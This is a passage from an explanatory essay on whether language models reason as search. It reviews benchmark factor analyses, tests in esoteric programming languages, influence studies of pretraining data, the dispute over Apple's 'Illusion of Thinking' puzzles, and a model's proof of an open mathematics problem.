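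Zhu then tried to predict each of four benchmarks of paid professional work from the other eleven. A single average score explained 77 per cent of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors lost this advantage with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. The scores probably reflect more than one ability, but the abilities beyond a model's general level add little to predictions.

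The smaller factors don't clearly separate reasoning from knowledge either. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the second most important pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics. This looks more like one company's priorities than a basic division between mental abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers 60 models and 44 tasks, divides "reasoning" itself into several narrower skills. The number of factors depends heavily on the choice of tests and on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding factors.

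*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the result that seems most favourable to the search view. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent after reasoning models appeared. Krakauer suggests that a second factor now separates "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". One would expect this if developers had begun to improve the policy faster than the stock of knowledge.

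However, the figure of 64 per cent rests on only four models, and Krakauer says the data are too few to confirm a second factor. The labels are also doubtful, since they count school word problems and programming as recall. A larger analysis in the same paper, with 19 models, found a small second factor, but the main test of general knowledge was almost unrelated to it.

A direct comparison of two models is better evidence than any of these averages that knowledge and mathematical problem-solving can vary independently. In Ma and Hewitt's results, the smallest model answered about 12 per cent of the trivia questions and solved about 65 per cent of the MATH problems, while GPT-OSS-20B with thinking off answered 45 per cent of the trivia questions and solved 26 per cent of the MATH problems. A model can therefore be much better at one than the other when someone trains or runs it in an unusual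 way. The two abilities usually improve together because developers want both.

### Familiar algorithms in unfamiliar languages

A stricter test of general reasoning keeps the problem the same and makes the available steps unfamiliar. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, did this with two rarely used programming languages. Brainf\*\*k has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge program is a grid of symbols that the computer can read in any direction. The prompt explained each language in full and gave at least one example.

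The tasks would be trivial in Python. In Brainf\*\*k, GPT-4o never correctly copied a five-character input or sorted five items. The reasoning model o1 copied correctly 95 per cent of the time but sorted correctly only 1 per cent. In Befunge, several models learned to print two-letter words from the examples. None of the six models, including o1, could write a program for factorials, and only one produced a correct program for Fibonacci numbers.

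Han and colleagues conclude that models learn reasoning together with the material they practise it on, and so can't easily apply it elsewhere. They propose training models with rewards from the start, using simple artificial tasks, and keeping knowledge in a separate memory. They compare this with Go, where a program that learned from scratch overtook one that began by imitating people. Learning from scratch is far easier in Go, because random moves are still legal and every game has a result. A language model that picked words at random would almost never earn a reward, so Han and colleagues want to begin with artificial tasks and a small vocabulary.

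In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) repeated the idea with more recent models. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and posed them in five obscure programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any of the obscure languages was 11.2 per cent, by GPT-5.4, which could run its program and correct it up to five times. Without such feedback, the models solved only problems in the easiest quarter.

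This is strong evidence against a skill that works equally well everywhere, but weaker evidence against reasoning as search. The inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, so the test combines unfamiliarity with long, awkward programs. If a program needs 100 commands and a model gets each one right with probability 0.99, the whole program is right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent at a probability of 0.95. A policy that is slightly worse at each step would therefore fail almost as often as one with no general ability. Newer models may also do better, since the test covers nothing after GPT-5.4.

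### Procedures and approximate retrieval

Models may struggle with unfamiliar languages because of what they learn from their training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's answers. The answers to factual questions often appeared in those documents, but the answers to mathematical questions rarely did. The same documents tended to influence the model's answers to many mathematical questions that needed the same method, and they often showed how to carry out that method in formulas or code.

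So the models were not just repeating answers, but they did depend on having seen the procedure. Of the results here, this comes closest to being evidence for two mechanisms, because learning a fact seems to depend on a few particular documents, while learning a method draws on many documents that demonstrate it. However, this is a difference in the training data, and the network may still use facts and methods in the same way.

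Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, the chain of thought fills the model's context with text that makes a correct continuation more likely. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter, although related ones may help.

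This account of recall fits Gekhman and colleagues' experiments well, since both filler and related facts helped their model. It also explains why irrelevant text can accompany correct answers, as in the maze experiments. It fits less well with cases where changing a written number changes the answer, or where a weak model can use the opening of a stronger model's chain.

The hypothesis also resembles amortised search, because a trained policy retrieves a good next step for a situation that resembles earlier ones. If a model retrieves familiar steps one at a time and joins them in a new order, Kambhampati could call the process retrieval, and Newell and Simon could call it search. The disagreement is over how much a model can recombine. Kambhampati thinks that models usually learn many examples of what the steps in a kind of problem look like, rather than the general algorithm behind it.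 If so, their success rate should fall quickly as the steps become less familiar, even when the number of steps stays the same. The tests with unfamiliar languages come close to showing this, but they don't hold program length constant.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, Apple researchers published a study that many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) describes the study's design and then criticises it. Apple's team used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The team compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, and checked every move.

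On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better with less text. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain difficulty every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt contained a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of disks as without it.

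Khan and colleagues reply that the models ran out of space. A tower of $N$ disks needs $2^N-1$ moves, and each move takes about 8 tokens to write. A 13-disk solution therefore has 8,191 moves and takes about 65,500 tokens, slightly over the models' limit of 64,000. They add that the models' thinking also uses some of this space, so the true limit must be below 13 disks. But by their own figures, a 12-disk solution takes about 32,800 tokens, which would fit even after 20,000 tokens of thinking. The limit therefore explains failures only at 13 disks or more.

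They also point out that small errors compound. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.9999 would complete all 8,191 moves only 44 per cent of the time. This is a fair objection to treating one wrong move as a failure to reason. But the same model would solve a 10-disk tower 90 per cent of the time, so a collapse with fewer disks would imply a much higher error rate. Another critic, Lawsen, raised the more basic problem that some of the puzzles in the study had no solution.

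Khan and colleagues' last argument is that Apple's team did not let the models write and run programs. Khan's team allowed this on a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes classified solvable versions as impossible. With tools, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It simulated one plan, which failed, and switched to another that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, settled on a faulty plan even with tools and did not detect the fault. Khan and colleagues describe o4-mini's behaviour in Newell and Simon's terms, as a search that can backtrack from a dead end. This is a case study of only two models on one puzzle, but it clearly shows behaviour that Apple's test did not allow.

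Under the search definition, the Tower of Hanoi was a strange choice for testing reasoning. Once a model has the algorithm, solving the puzzle takes no more search than tracking the five cups. The puzzle measures whether the model can carry out thousands of obvious steps without a mistake, which is still worth knowing. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that people want AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

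Bubeck called Apple's results "wrong" and blamed the well-known failure they showed on a quirk of training. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, and that it would be interesting to repeat the tests. The article doesn't report that anyone has done so, though his claim is plausible given how much models have improved.

### What a new proof can show about mechanism

Many earlier skeptics predicted that models would fail on anything unlike their training data. Open problems in mathematics test this prediction well because nobody has written down the answers. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck says the model worked through its own chain of thought, without a program to check its proof along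 the way.

The model can't have retrieved a finished solution, since none existed. It must have produced, or at least ended with, a long series of valid steps. That is hard to reconcile with a version of approximate retrieval in which models only repeat familiar solutions with small changes. Kambhampati himself said of the result that "we are in wondrous times", but he still doubts the usual explanations of how such models work.

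The proof gives much less information about how the model found it. A valid proof could come from a search written out in the chain of thought, a search inside the network, or a very good sense of which known ideas belong together. OpenAI published only a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't alter the steps and see whether the result changes. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI reasoning at the Santa Fe Institute, compares the situation with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, whose predictions scientists can use even though nobody understands its internal workings. The comparison works best where people can check the results. In fields without a good verifier, Mitchell says, people need a system to be right for the right reasons before they can trust it.
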